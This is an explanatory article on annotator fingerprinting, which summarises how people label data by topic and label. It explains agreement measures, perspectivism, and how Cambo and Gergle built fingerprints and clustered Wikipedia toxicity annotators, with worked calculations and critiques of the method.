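# Annotator fingerprinting: what labelling patterns show about the people behind a dataset

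## What is an annotator fingerprint, and what is it meant to show?

An annotator fingerprint is a numerical summary of which labels a person gives to which kinds of item in a dataset. The items can be comments, images or pairs of chatbot answers. The person, an annotator, has judged them one by one: toxic or harmless, bird or no bird, first answer better or second. Two researchers at Northwestern University, Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, introduced the term. They wanted a way to compare annotators with each other, and with the models that developers train on annotators' labels, so as to find out whose judgements a model reproduces. (Engineers also speak of fingerprinting a model in order to prove who owns it, which is a separate technique.)

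### From five labels to one

A labelled dataset starts with items and a set of instructions. To build one about toxic comments, developers gather comments from a website, write a question about them and fix the permitted answers. They then post the task on a crowdsourcing platform, where workers label small batches of items, often for a set sum per item. Several workers label each item, because any one of them may misread it or click at random. Most training methods expect a single answer per item, however, so the developers merge the labels, a step called aggregation. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) lists the usual methods: a majority vote, an average, or adjudication, where an "expert" (often one of the dataset's authors) settles the disputed cases.

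A majority vote does little harm when the outvoted label was a mistake, but it does more harm when the same annotators are outvoted each time for the same reason. Suppose five annotators label eight comments.

| Comments | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eli | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two threats | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Two thank-you notes | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
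| Four comments that swear at nobody in particular | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | toxic | not toxic |

The annotators vote three to two for "not toxic" on all four swearing comments, so that is the published label. Dev and Eli labelled all four "toxic", but the finished dataset doesn't show their consistent disagreement. Collecting more comments of this kind would not change that, because two annotators out of five would be outvoted every time.

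Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well each annotator's labels matched the majority label in existing datasets. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels that discounts matches due to chance. In a dataset of 58,011 texts with emotion labels, 27 of the 82 annotators agreed poorly with the majority label for "disgust" (a kappa below 0.3). Some of the 27 may have worked carelessly, but carelessness alone is a weak explanation because most of the 82 matched the majority label for "joy" about equally well. Disgust may be harder to recognise in writing, or people may differ over what counts as disgust, but the kappa scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

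How much an outsider can learn about the annotators depends on what the developers release. Many publish only the merged label. Others add the share of annotators who chose each answer. In the example, this would mark the swearing comments as 40% toxic, which shows that the annotators disagreed but not that the same two people were outvoted every time. Seeing that requires disaggregated labels, where each annotator's label is listed separately with a code that shows which labels came from the same annotator. Some datasets also attach background information, such as age or gender, to each code. Fingerprinting needs the codes, and Cambo and Gergle note that their study would have been impossible without them.

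### What an agreement score leaves out

Before merging labels, developers commonly check inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different people give the same label to the same item. A plain percentage flatters the data, since two people who guess will also match some of the time, and will match often if one label is much commoner than the rest. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

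$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, meaning (for simple categories) the proportion of mismatches when one pairs up the labels within each item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if chance alone had dealt the same labels out to the items. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. Agreement no better than chance gives 0. The measure works with any number of annotators and with gaps in the data, which suits crowd work, where hardly anyone labels everything.

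Krippendorff's smallest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who sort ten items into 0 and 1. They disagree on four of the ten, or 40%. Because 14 of their 20 labels are 0, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 44% of pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.44, or 0.095 using unrounded figures, which is barely above the 0 expected from chance. By Krippendorff's convention, which Cambo and Gergle quote, researchers require an alpha of at least 0.8, and 0.667 is the lowest value that can support even tentative conclusions. Widely used datasets can fall well short of that minimum. The Wikipedia comments that Cambo and Gergle analysed have an alpha of 0.45.

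The eight comments in the table give an alpha of 0.41. Suppose two people still called each swearing comment toxic, but the pair changed each time: Ana and Ben, then Carla and Dev, then Eli and Ana, then Ben and Carla. The dissent would now be scattered, with no minority reading, but alpha would still be 0.41 because the calculation uses the number of times each label occurs within each item and ignores who gave it. A developer who reads the low score as a quality problem and drops Dev and Eli from the original table would raise alpha to a perfect 1 by removing their view.

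Low agreement can come from a confusing task, too few workers, poor work or a real difference of outlook, and Cambo and Gergle make the point that agreement measures do not tell these apart. The distinction matters in practice, because vague instructions call for a rewrite and careless workers for removal, while neither remedy suits people who understood the question and answered it differently. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the possible causes into a statistical model borrowed from survey research and psychometrics:

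$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$. It depends on the reading of the item that people share ($\mu_j$), how this annotator's settled view of the item differs from that reading ($\delta_{ij}$), how hard or ambiguous the item is for everybody ($\beta_j$), the annotator's steady habits across items, such as strictness or a tendency to miss subtle cues ($\rho_i$), and passing noise, such as fatigue ($\sigma_{ijt}$). With only one label per person per item, a settled disagreement looks the same as a slip caused by fatigue, because in both cases one annotator differs from the others on one item. Asking the same person again helps to distinguish them.

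### Disagreement as information

Researchers long treated most of this variation as noise to remove. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term human label variation for the part that is plausible rather than the result of inattention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is all right and replies that they are just mad at their agent, the answer could arguably be labelled yes or no. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites earlier work on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) in which disagreement persisted even as researchers collected more ratings.

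Perspectivism is the research programme that builds on this idea. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which developers take several perspectives into account while collecting labels, from a strong form, in which they also carry those perspectives into the model's output. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) trace part of the older practice to a confusion over the word "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from it is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator who belongs to the community that a comment is about may understand it better than the others do, and the average could then reflect the other annotators' prejudice.

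Some labels are not worth keeping, even under perspectivism. Crowd workers sometimes spam, and a project that no longer judges quality by agreement needs another way to catch them. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items on which no reasonable person would differ and checking how long the work took. Whether a label is wrong also depends on the dataset's purpose. Dev and Eli could be wrong if the developer wanted annotators to apply a platform's written policy and leave their own experience aside, a possibility that Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) raise in *Whose Ground Truth?*.

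It is also hard to predict which tasks annotators will label consistently. Plank gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example of a question with a clear answer, but Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of image labels in which people disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

### The view from somewhere

The purpose of fingerprinting comes from an older argument about knowledge. In *Situated Knowledges*, an essay on feminism and science, Haraway (1988) attacked the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere", which she called the god trick. She argued that every observer looks from a particular place, with a particular body, history and set of instruments, and that people who hide their position when they make a claim also escape responsibility for it. She also rejected the relativist idea that all views are equally good, which she saw as another way of being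 nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally. She thought objectivity comes from partial views whose holders say where they stand and can be held to account for those views.

Social scientists who work with interviews and fieldwork use the term "positionality" for the way a researcher's social position (gender, class, country, politics and the experience that goes with them) shapes what they notice and how they judge it. Many state their own positionality in print as part of their method. Denton and colleagues apply the idea to annotators. They complain that dataset developers seldom document annotators' positionality and that crowdsourcing platforms treat workers as interchangeable.

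Cambo and Gergle extend the idea to the model itself. Somebody chose which comments to collect, how to word the question, how to merge the answers, which learning algorithm to use and which errors to tolerate. Annotators made thousands more choices, one each time they settled on a label. The classifier's output appears neutral, although all of these decisions shape it. Cambo and Gergle call the result model positionality, meaning where a model's judgements sit among those of the people who built it, labelled its data or have to live with its decisions. Finding that position requires describing people and models in the same form. The fingerprint, which in their version is a matrix of topics against labels, can describe both because a model can label comments too.

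The comparison assumes, as Cambo and Gergle state openly, that "annotators with similar positions will label similar data with similar labels". They need this assumption because two annotators in a large dataset may have hardly any items in common, so one can compare only how they label the same kinds of item. The assumption is reasonable, but anyone who reads a fingerprint has to infer position from labels, which is less secure than predicting labels from position. For example, two annotators who both mark swearing as toxic would have matching fingerprints even if one did so because strangers had abused him online and the other because he took the instructions literally.

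The paper also switches between two meanings of "position", a person's place in society and a stance on the matter in hand, such as how much rudeness a discussion can bear. When Cambo and Gergle group annotators with similar fingerprints, which they call position mining, the positions they find are stances. They recommend the method for not depending on demographic categories, since people who share a gender or an age often judge differently. Haraway similarly denied that belonging to a group automatically gives a person that group's view, and held that people do not have immediate access even to themselves.

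### Three claims in one word

The metaphor comes from policing, where a fingerprint is a lasting mark unique to one person. Applied to labels, it can suggest that annotators differ systematically, that their differences reflect their social position, or that a labelling pattern identifies the individual annotator. A dataset may support any one of these claims without supporting the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

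Showing that annotators differ systematically requires labels from several people on the same or comparable items, and a check that the differences are larger than chance would produce. Repeat labels from the same people strengthen the case. VariErr, a collection of 500 sentence pairs, has both shared items and repeat judgements. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other and wrote down their reasons, then two months later reviewed the pooled answers without knowing whose they were. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four differ in how often they use each label and in how well each pair of them agrees. Chew and colleagues estimated how much items, annotators and occasions each contributed to the variation in the same data. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items varied most (a standard deviation of 0.74 on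 the model's log-odds scale), followed by annotators (0.30) and occasions (0.22). When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves, annotators varied far more than items (1.19 against 0.05). The annotators did differ, but four is a small sample, and the 1.19 reflects differences in how readily they rejected their own earlier answers, which may come from care or self-criticism more than outlook.

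Labels alone cannot show whether such differences reflect social position. Researchers also need independent information about the annotators, usually from a questionnaire, and enough people in each group to tell a group tendency from a few unusual members. They must also rule out other causes, such as severity (a general tendency to give harsher or milder labels than others would) or a different reading of the instructions. Fleisig and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how an individual behaves from the average of a group. Even when the averages of two groups really differ, the groups can overlap so much that a single annotator's fingerprint gives almost no information about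 which group that person belongs to.

A labelling pattern could identify an annotator only if it were rare enough to single out one person among thousands, steady enough to recur in another dataset, and possible to match with a record that carries a name. Cambo and Gergle neither need nor test these conditions, because position mining relies on many fingerprints being alike. An annotator could also be easy to recognise for reasons that have no social meaning. For example, a habit of marking every comment written in capital letters as toxic might stand out among thousands of annotators but reveal nothing about that person's class, gender or politics.

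## How is a fingerprint built from someone's labels?

The most direct way to compare two annotators is to take the items that both of them labelled and count how often they agree. Large datasets seldom provide enough shared items. The Wikipedia toxicity data that Cambo and Gergle used contain 1,598,289 labels from 3,591 annotators on 159,686 comments, or about 445 labels per annotator. If the platform hands out comments at random, an annotator with 445 of them has a chance of 445 in 159,686 of receiving any particular one. The number of comments that two such annotators can expect to share is therefore

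$$\frac{445 \times 445}{159{,}686} \approx 1.2$$

The figure hardly depends on the assumption of randomness. Ten annotators labelled each comment, which makes 45 pairs per comment and about 7.2 million in the dataset. The 3,591 annotators can form about 6.4 million different pairs, so the average pair both labelled 1.1 comments, however the platform distributed them. *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) counts 4,301 annotators in the same data, which would lower the expected overlap to 0.9. Annotators with small workloads share even fewer comments. Two who each label 100 random comments would share 0.06 on average.

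A single shared comment is almost useless for comparing two annotators, because they can only agree or disagree on it, and it is probably a harmless comment that nearly everyone labels the same way. For a companion dataset of Wikipedia comments, *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) reports that a majority of annotators saw a personal attack in only 11.7% of comments.

Developers could ask every annotator to label every item. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) describes how Sap and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 641 annotators each rating the same 12 posts. Twelve posts are too few to show how a person treats different kinds of comment, and having every annotator label every Wikipedia comment would take 573 million labels, over 350 times as many as the dataset has. Overlap can also be concentrated in a few items. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that the number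 of annotators per text in a Jigsaw toxicity dataset ranged from 3 to 4,936. Control items are another source of overlap, but developers choose them because they have clear answers. Wulczyn and colleagues removed anyone who got fewer than 70% of the control items right, so the remaining annotators largely agree on them.

### Comparing people on the same items

Cambo and Gergle started from CrowdTruth, a framework for measuring disagreement among crowd workers. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, turn each person's answer on each item into a worker vector, a list of ones and zeros with one place for every permitted label. Suppose a form lets annotators tick "insult", "threat" and "profanity". Someone who ticks insult and profanity gets the vector (1, 0, 1), and someone who ticks only insult gets (1, 0, 0). The framework compares such vectors by cosine similarity:

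$$\cos(f, g) = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, which is 1 here. The denominator is the product of the lists' geometric lengths, √2 and 1, so the similarity is 0.71. Lists that are proportional to each other score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Where annotators may choose only one label, as on the Wikipedia toxicity scale, two worker vectors always score either 1 or 0.

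Dumitrache and colleagues measure how far a worker agrees with the others by averaging these similarities over all the items they share. They suggest this measure can help identify "communities of thought". They also compare each worker's answers on an item with everyone else's combined answers, and multiply the two figures to get a worker quality score. The scores weight one another, so disagreement over an unclear sentence should lower a worker's score less, and disagreement from an unreliable worker should not make a clear sentence look ambiguous. Because each score depends on the others, the calculation starts with all of them at 1 and repeats until they stabilise.

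All of this requires annotators to have labelled the same items. Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* describes the underlying idea as measuring a crowd's annotations "on the same objects of interpretation". The Wikipedia data have enough overlap for some purposes. An annotator with 445 comments, each labelled by nine other people, takes part in about 4,000 comparisons, which is enough to estimate how typical that annotator is of the crowd. Balayn and colleagues used CrowdTruth scores on these data to remove likely spammers, and then found that only 0.09% of the annotators (about four people) agreed with the majority every time. It is harder to tell which annotators resemble each other, because the 4,000 comparisons are spread across so many people that most pairs of annotators have only one comparison or none.

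A typicality score also penalises annotators who hold a minority view. In the eight-comment example in the previous section, only Dev and Eli labelled the swearing comments toxic. Before any weighting, their average agreement with the others is 0.63, compared with 0.75 for Ana, Ben and Carla. Their lower quality scores would then give their labels less influence on everyone else's scores, even though both labelled consistently.

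### From comments to topics

To find comments similar enough to stand in for shared ones, Cambo and Gergle use topic modelling, a statistical way of finding groups of words that tend to occur together. Their particular method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats every comment as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of probabilities for words. One topic might give high probabilities to "source", "article" and "reference", another to insults. The probability of finding the word $w$ in comment $d$ is then

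$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk}\, \phi_{kw}$$

where $K$ is the number of topics, $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the comment and $\phi_{kw}$ is the probability of the word within that topic. Nobody tells the program what the topics are. It searches for values of $\theta$ and $\phi$ that make the words in the actual comments as probable as possible, and a person then reads each topic's commonest words to work out what it is about.

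The researcher does have to choose the number of topics. Cambo and Gergle tried models with 2 to 20 and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text. A perplexity of 500 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as picking among 500 equally likely words. The model with 13 topics had the lowest perplexity, both on the comments used to fit it and on comments held back for testing. Thirteen is therefore a sensible number of topics for predicting vocabulary, but it was not chosen to separate the comments that annotators disagree about, and a model with slightly higher perplexity might separate them better.

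### The matrix

With the topics in place, building a fingerprint takes little more than sorting and adding. Take all the comments that one annotator labelled and sort them into piles by the label given. Then combine the topic shares of the comments in each pile. Each pile becomes one column of a table and each topic one row. In symbols, the entry for annotator $a$, topic $k$ and label $\ell$ is

$$F_a[k, \ell] = \sum_{d \in D_{a\ell}} \theta_{dk}$$

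where $D_{a\ell}$ is the pile of comments to which $a$ gave label $\ell$. If a comment is 70% about sources and 30% insult, and the annotator calls it very toxic, it adds 0.7 to the "very toxic" column in the row for sources and 0.3 in the row for insults. (The formula is the plainest reading of the paper, which says only that the topic vectors are aggregated.) The Wikipedia scale has five steps, from −2 for "very toxic" to +2 for "very healthy", so 13 topics yield a matrix of 65 numbers.

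Cambo and Gergle then flatten the matrix, writing its rows one after another as a single list, and compare the lists by cosine similarity. The order of the numbers does not matter if it is the same for everyone. Total workload does not matter either, so an annotator who labelled 1,000 comments can perfectly match one who labelled 100 if their numbers are in the same proportions.

Choosing the number of topics involves a trade-off. With a single topic, the fingerprint would only count how often a person uses each label. If every comment were its own topic, the original problem would return, because two annotators' matrices would overlap only on the one comment they shared. With thirteen topics, the average annotator's 445 comments are spread unevenly over 65 cells, with a mean of about seven per cell. If toxic labels are about as common as personal attacks in the companion data, an annotator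 gives about 52 of them. That is about two for each of the 26 cells that combine a topic with a toxic label, which are the cells where we would most like to see differences.

The most common labels also dominate the comparison. Suppose one annotator labels 10 of 100 comments on a single topic toxic and 90 healthy, while another labels all 100 healthy. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, although they disagree about every comment that either of them considered toxic. The second annotator may not have read the comments. Balayn and colleagues observed that most spammers in the Wikipedia data repeatedly chose one positive label, and so appeared to agree well with the majority. Their fingerprints would resemble those of very lenient annotators.

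### What people saw and how they judged

A fingerprint records labels together with the comments that received them, so two people can have different fingerprints merely because they saw different comments. For example, suppose there are two topics, insults and disputes about sources, and two labels, toxic and healthy. Each comment belongs entirely to one topic, and each annotator labels ten comments. The numbers below are the flattened matrices.

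| Annotator | Insults, toxic | Insults, healthy | Sources, toxic | Sources, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A and B follow the same rule, labelling insults toxic and disputes about sources healthy. They differ only in what the platform sent them, since A received mostly insults and B mostly disputes. C saw the same ten comments as A but considers the disputes toxic as well. A good measure of outlook would therefore put A closer to B than to C.

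The raw numbers give the opposite result. For A and B, the numerator of the cosine formula is 8 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 32 and the denominator is 68, so their similarity is 0.47. For A and C, the numerator is 64 and the similarity is 0.94. A researcher grouping these annotators would put A with C and leave out B, even though B agrees with A about everything and C disagrees with A about an entire topic.

Dividing each topic's numbers by that topic's total fixes this, because each row then records the proportion of the topic's comments that received each label. A and B both become (1, 0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 1. C becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and its similarity to A falls to 0.5. Raw sums mix what people saw with how they judged it, so a raw fingerprint cannot by itself support a claim about someone's outlook.

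Dividing by the total can give too much weight to a few comments. C's judgement of source disputes rests on two comments, but after the division it counts for as much as the eight insults. A common precaution is to add a small constant to every cell before dividing. Adding 1 gives a similarity of 0.97 for A and B and 0.83 for A and C, so the order is still right and the two comments carry less weight. This does not correct for differences within a topic, where one annotator may happen to see milder insults than another. To correct for those, one can compare each label with the labels that the other nine annotators gave to the same comment, and only then sort the differences by topic.

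Cambo and Gergle describe no normalisation of this kind. They refer readers to Cambo's 2020 doctoral dissertation for details of the topic modelling, so it is unclear from the paper alone whether the effect is present in the study's fingerprints. In a later summary of the work, Cambo wrote that a fingerprint represents both the judgements and the content they apply to, which fits raw sums better than proportions.

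### How far random assignment helps

According to the paper, the platform showed each annotator random comments from a sample of Wikipedia's discussion pages. This considerably reduces the problem for people who labelled many comments. If a topic accounts for one thirteenth of the material, an annotator with 445 random comments will see about 34 on that topic, and two thirds of such annotators will see between 29 and 40. A contrast as extreme as the one between A and B would practically never arise among them, but it can among annotators who labelled few comments. Someone with 50 comments would see about four on the topic, and one such annotator in ten would see one or none.

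Random assignment also has to apply to the whole collection. Wulczyn and colleagues built their personal-attack data from 37,611 randomly chosen comments, of which 0.9% were attacks, and 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, of which 16.9% were attacks. An annotator who labelled 445 comments from the random sample would see about four attacks, while one who labelled 445 from the blocked users would see about 75. Shuffling the two sets together evens out this difference, but if a platform posts them one after the other, people who joined in different weeks would end up with different raw fingerprints even if they judged identically.

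Cambo is the one person in the study who certainly did not see a random selection of comments. To find his own position among the crowd, he labelled 97 comments, chosen to range evenly from those on which the two main groups of annotators agreed to those on which they disagreed most. A random selection would have consisted mostly of uncontroversial comments. His choice was reasonable for learning about the disputes, but it gave him a very different mix from everyone else's, and with raw sums the mix affects the position of his fingerprint. He could not have compared himself with the crowd on just those 97 comments either, because annotators had labelled, on average, fewer than one of them (0.27).

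Models are easier to compare with an annotator, because a classifier can label exactly the comments that the annotator saw. Any difference between the two fingerprints must then come from the labels. Researchers who care about groups more than individuals can also solve the problem when they collect the data. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gave three pools of annotators the same 25,500 comments in random order, with five annotators from each pool labelling every comment. All three pools therefore saw the same comments, although individual annotators did not.

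### What the topics lose

LDA uses word counts and ignores word order, so it can separate comments about wars from comments about formatting but has trouble with features that determine whether a remark is offensive, such as its target. Wulczyn and colleagues gave their annotators separate boxes for an attack on the reader ("you suck"), an attack on somebody else ("Bob sucks") and an attack that the writer only reports ("Bob said Henri sucks"). An annotator may find the first unacceptable and the third harmless, but the three use many of the same words and are likely to have similar topic shares. Cambo encountered this problem when he examined his own fingerprint. He recalled comments in which an editor had repeated another editor's profanities to complain about them, and concluded that such comments are inherently hard to label.

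A fingerprint that counts labels by topic can also miss disagreements about irony. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) distinguishes explicit abuse, such as slurs, from implicit abuse, which writers disguise with sarcasm or ambiguous terms, often without profanity. Suppose that a topic contains five polite sneers and five friendly comments full of swearing. One annotator marks only the sneers as toxic, and another marks only the swearing. They disagree about all ten comments, but their fingerprints for this topic are identical because each annotator gave five toxic and five healthy labels.

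Context is missing because the annotators saw each comment without the conversation around it. When one editor accused another of misconduct, an annotator had to guess who was in the right, and a guess looks the same in the matrix as a considered opinion. Better topics would not fix this. Cambo and Gergle accept that their topics lose information, and in their view a researcher should choose topics openly and reflect on the choice.

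### The order of the labels

The five toxicity labels form a scale, but cosine similarity treats them as five unrelated categories. Three annotators might each label ten comments on one topic, with the first giving every comment −2, the second −1 and the third +2. The first annotator's similarity to each of the others would be 0, even though the second is only one step milder and the third takes the opposite view. An annotator who merely avoids the end of the scale can therefore appear to have a completely different outlook.

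Cambo and Gergle call their assumption "somewhat naïve" for this reason. They suggest borrowing measures from image comparison, which account for neighbouring values, or measuring how far each annotator differs from the average. Another simple option is to use cumulative columns, which count comments labelled −2, then −1 or lower, then 0 or lower, and so on. The first annotator's similarity to the second then rises to 0.89, compared with 0.45 for the third. For their CrowdTruth scores, Balayn and colleagues merged the five labels into two, counting −2 and −1 as toxic and the rest as non-toxic. This removes the artificial gap between the first two annotators, but also any real difference in how strongly they object.

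### Embeddings instead of topics

A newer way of describing comments is to use text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network produces for a piece of text, with similar texts usually receiving similar lists. Unlike LDA, the network can take word order into account and recognise a paraphrase that uses different words. A researcher could sort the comments into groups by their embeddings and use these groups as the rows of the fingerprint. Everything else in the construction would stay the same. (Some other methods train a model to learn a list of numbers for each annotator directly.)

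An ordinary embedding can put two comments close together because they share a subject, even when they express opposite opinions about it. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, developed "stance-aware" embeddings to keep such statements apart. For toxicity, the relevant distinction might be between an insult and a complaint about an insult, and a researcher would have to read examples to check that the chosen embedding separates the two.

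Embeddings are also harder to interpret. A topic comes with a list of its most common words, but the individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning to a person, so somebody has to read the comments in each group and describe it. Finer groups would also spread each person's labels more thinly. With 100 groups and five labels, the matrix would have 500 cells, and the average annotator's 445 comments would average less than one per cell.

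## What did the first study find when it grouped annotators by fingerprint?

Cambo and Gergle searched the Wikipedia toxicity data for groups of annotators with similar fingerprints, a method called position mining. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) had already studied Wikipedia toxicity labels and suggested that clustering might help to find groups with conflicting views of offence. In a summary of Cambo and Gergle's paper, Cambo described their version of position mining as "simply applying clustering" to fingerprint similarities, and invited more robust methods.

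### The ratings and the two clusters

The annotators rated the toxicity of each comment on a five-step scale, with these definitions:

| Score | Label | What the comment is like | Likely effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Very toxic | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful | Very likely to leave the discussion |
| −1 | Toxic | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | Somewhat likely to leave |
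| 0 | Neither | (no definition) | (no definition) |
| +1 | Healthy | Reasonable, civil or polite | Somewhat likely to want to continue |
| +2 | Very healthy | Very polite, thoughtful or helpful | Very likely to want to continue |

Ten annotators rated each comment, and their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues report the same figure for a different question, whether a comment contains a personal attack. For the toxicity scale, Binns and colleagues found an alpha of 0.47 among women and 0.49 among men, so annotators of the same gender agree barely more than annotators overall. Cambo and Gergle took the low agreement as a hint that the annotators held several different views of toxicity.

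Each fingerprint in this study has 65 numbers, so each annotator is a point in 65-dimensional space. Cambo and Gergle reduced that space to a few dimensions with UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that neighbours stay close. They then ran DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds crowded regions, on the result. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, but does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance. Points with enough neighbours inside the radius form the core of a cluster, cores within the radius of each other merge, and isolated points stay unassigned.

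Compression helps because points in 65 dimensions are rarely densely packed. In an example from UMAP's documentation, a close relative of DBSCAN assigned only 17% of images of handwritten digits to a cluster before UMAP compressed them and more than 99% afterwards, and the clusters largely matched the ten digits. That example had correct answers to check the clusters against, but nobody has them for annotators' positions.

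DBSCAN found two main clusters of annotators, Cluster 0 with 1,730 members and Cluster 1 with 900. The remaining 961 annotators, 27% of the total, belong to neither.

### How well separated are they?

Cambo and Gergle judged the clusters by their silhouette score. For each annotator, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of the same group and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The annotator's silhouette is

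$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all its members. It approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart. An annotator on the border between two groups scores 0, and one who is closer to the other group has a negative score. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as weak structure, above 0.5 as reasonable and above 0.7 as strong, although high scores are harder to reach in many dimensions.

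The two clusters scored 0.37, compared with 0.29 for clustering without UMAP. Cambo and Gergle also sorted the annotators by demographic factors, and none of these groupings reached 0.02. They consider the contrast worth noting because so many studies of algorithmic bias divide people by demography. (The dataset records age, gender, education and whether English is the annotator's first language, but not race, sexual orientation or politics.)

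The comparison is unfair to the gender groups, because a clustering algorithm searches for compact, well-separated groups, which is what the silhouette score measures. The categories "men" and "women" weren't chosen to separate fingerprints. DBSCAN can also leave out people who fit badly, while a grouping by gender must include everyone who stated their gender.

If points are spread evenly over a square, with no clusters, and the square is cut down the middle, the two halves have an average silhouette of about 0.35. If the same points are sorted into two groups by coin toss, the average is about 0. A contrast as large as the one between 0.37 and 0.02 can therefore appear in data that contain no groups.

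DBSCAN separates two clusters only if the area between them is thinly populated, so it would not split an evenly filled square. It must have found such a gap here, but UMAP may have created it. UMAP's own documentation calls clustering on its output "somewhat controversial", because the method doesn't fully preserve density and can split a single cluster. A silhouette score measured on the compressed map cannot reveal this because, as *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) explains, it reflects the quality of the map and not whether the map matches the original data.

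In *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, Contreras (2026) used 27 features to describe 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records. Contreras compressed the data with UMAP and clustered the result. The three clusters had a silhouette score of 0.82 on the UMAP map but only 0.06 on the original features. Contreras then shuffled each feature separately among the khipus, which destroys any real grouping, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 shuffled versions. About 16% of them scored at least as high as the real data on the map, and about 95% did so on the original features. The clusters followed how cataloguers had recorded, or failed to record, the direction in which the cords were twisted.

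Cambo and Gergle's score of 0.29 without UMAP is some evidence that the map did not create all of the separation between their groups, although an algorithm had chosen those groups for their separation too. The low demographic scores do not rule out small average differences, because two groups can differ slightly on average and still overlap almost completely, which gives a silhouette near 0. Binns and colleagues found a small difference of this kind in the toxicity ratings, where women's and men's average scores per comment differed by 0.043 points on the five-step scale.

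### The civility interpretation

To find out what the clusters disagreed about, Cambo and Gergle used Empath, a software package that counts words in 210 categories such as "swearing terms" or "business". For each annotator they took the comments that the person had rated toxic or very toxic and added up the words in each category. An annotator thus had 210 totals. For each category they compared the totals in Cluster 0 with those in Cluster 1 by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

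$$D = \max_x \left| F_0(x) - F_1(x) \right|$$

Here $F_0(x)$ is the proportion of annotators in Cluster 0 whose total is $x$ or less, and $F_1(x)$ is the same proportion for Cluster 1. $D$ would be 0 if the two clusters had identical totals, and 1 if every total in one cluster exceeded every total in the other. Since 210 tests are bound to produce some false positives, Cambo and Gergle applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

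"Negative emotion" came first, with a $D$ of 0.188, and several other leading categories concern feeling or conflict, including "ridicule", "swearing terms" and "aggression". Cambo and Gergle then read comments that Cluster 0 had rated far more toxic than Cluster 1 had. They found editors using profanity and graphic language to argue for what the editors thought was best for an article. In one comment, an editor tells another to shut up and calls him a racist who is too xenophobic to understand acupuncture. Cluster 0 most often rated it −2, while Cluster 1 most often rated it +1.

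From this, the researchers inferred that the clusters may differ in their sense of decorum, though they say they cannot be certain. On this reading, the larger cluster puts civil conversation before the quality of the article, while the smaller one tolerates crude language from someone trying to improve it. They connect this with a Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of men thought it more important to speak freely online than to feel welcome and safe, while 63% of women thought the opposite. They add that they favour communities where people feel welcome.

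The rating scale makes this hard to confirm. The scale measures whether a comment would drive the reader away, and has no separate question about the article. A rude comment with a good point about sources fits "toxic" because it is rude and "very healthy" because it is helpful. Two annotators who give civility and article quality the same weight could still choose opposite ends of the scale, depending on which word in the definitions they noticed.

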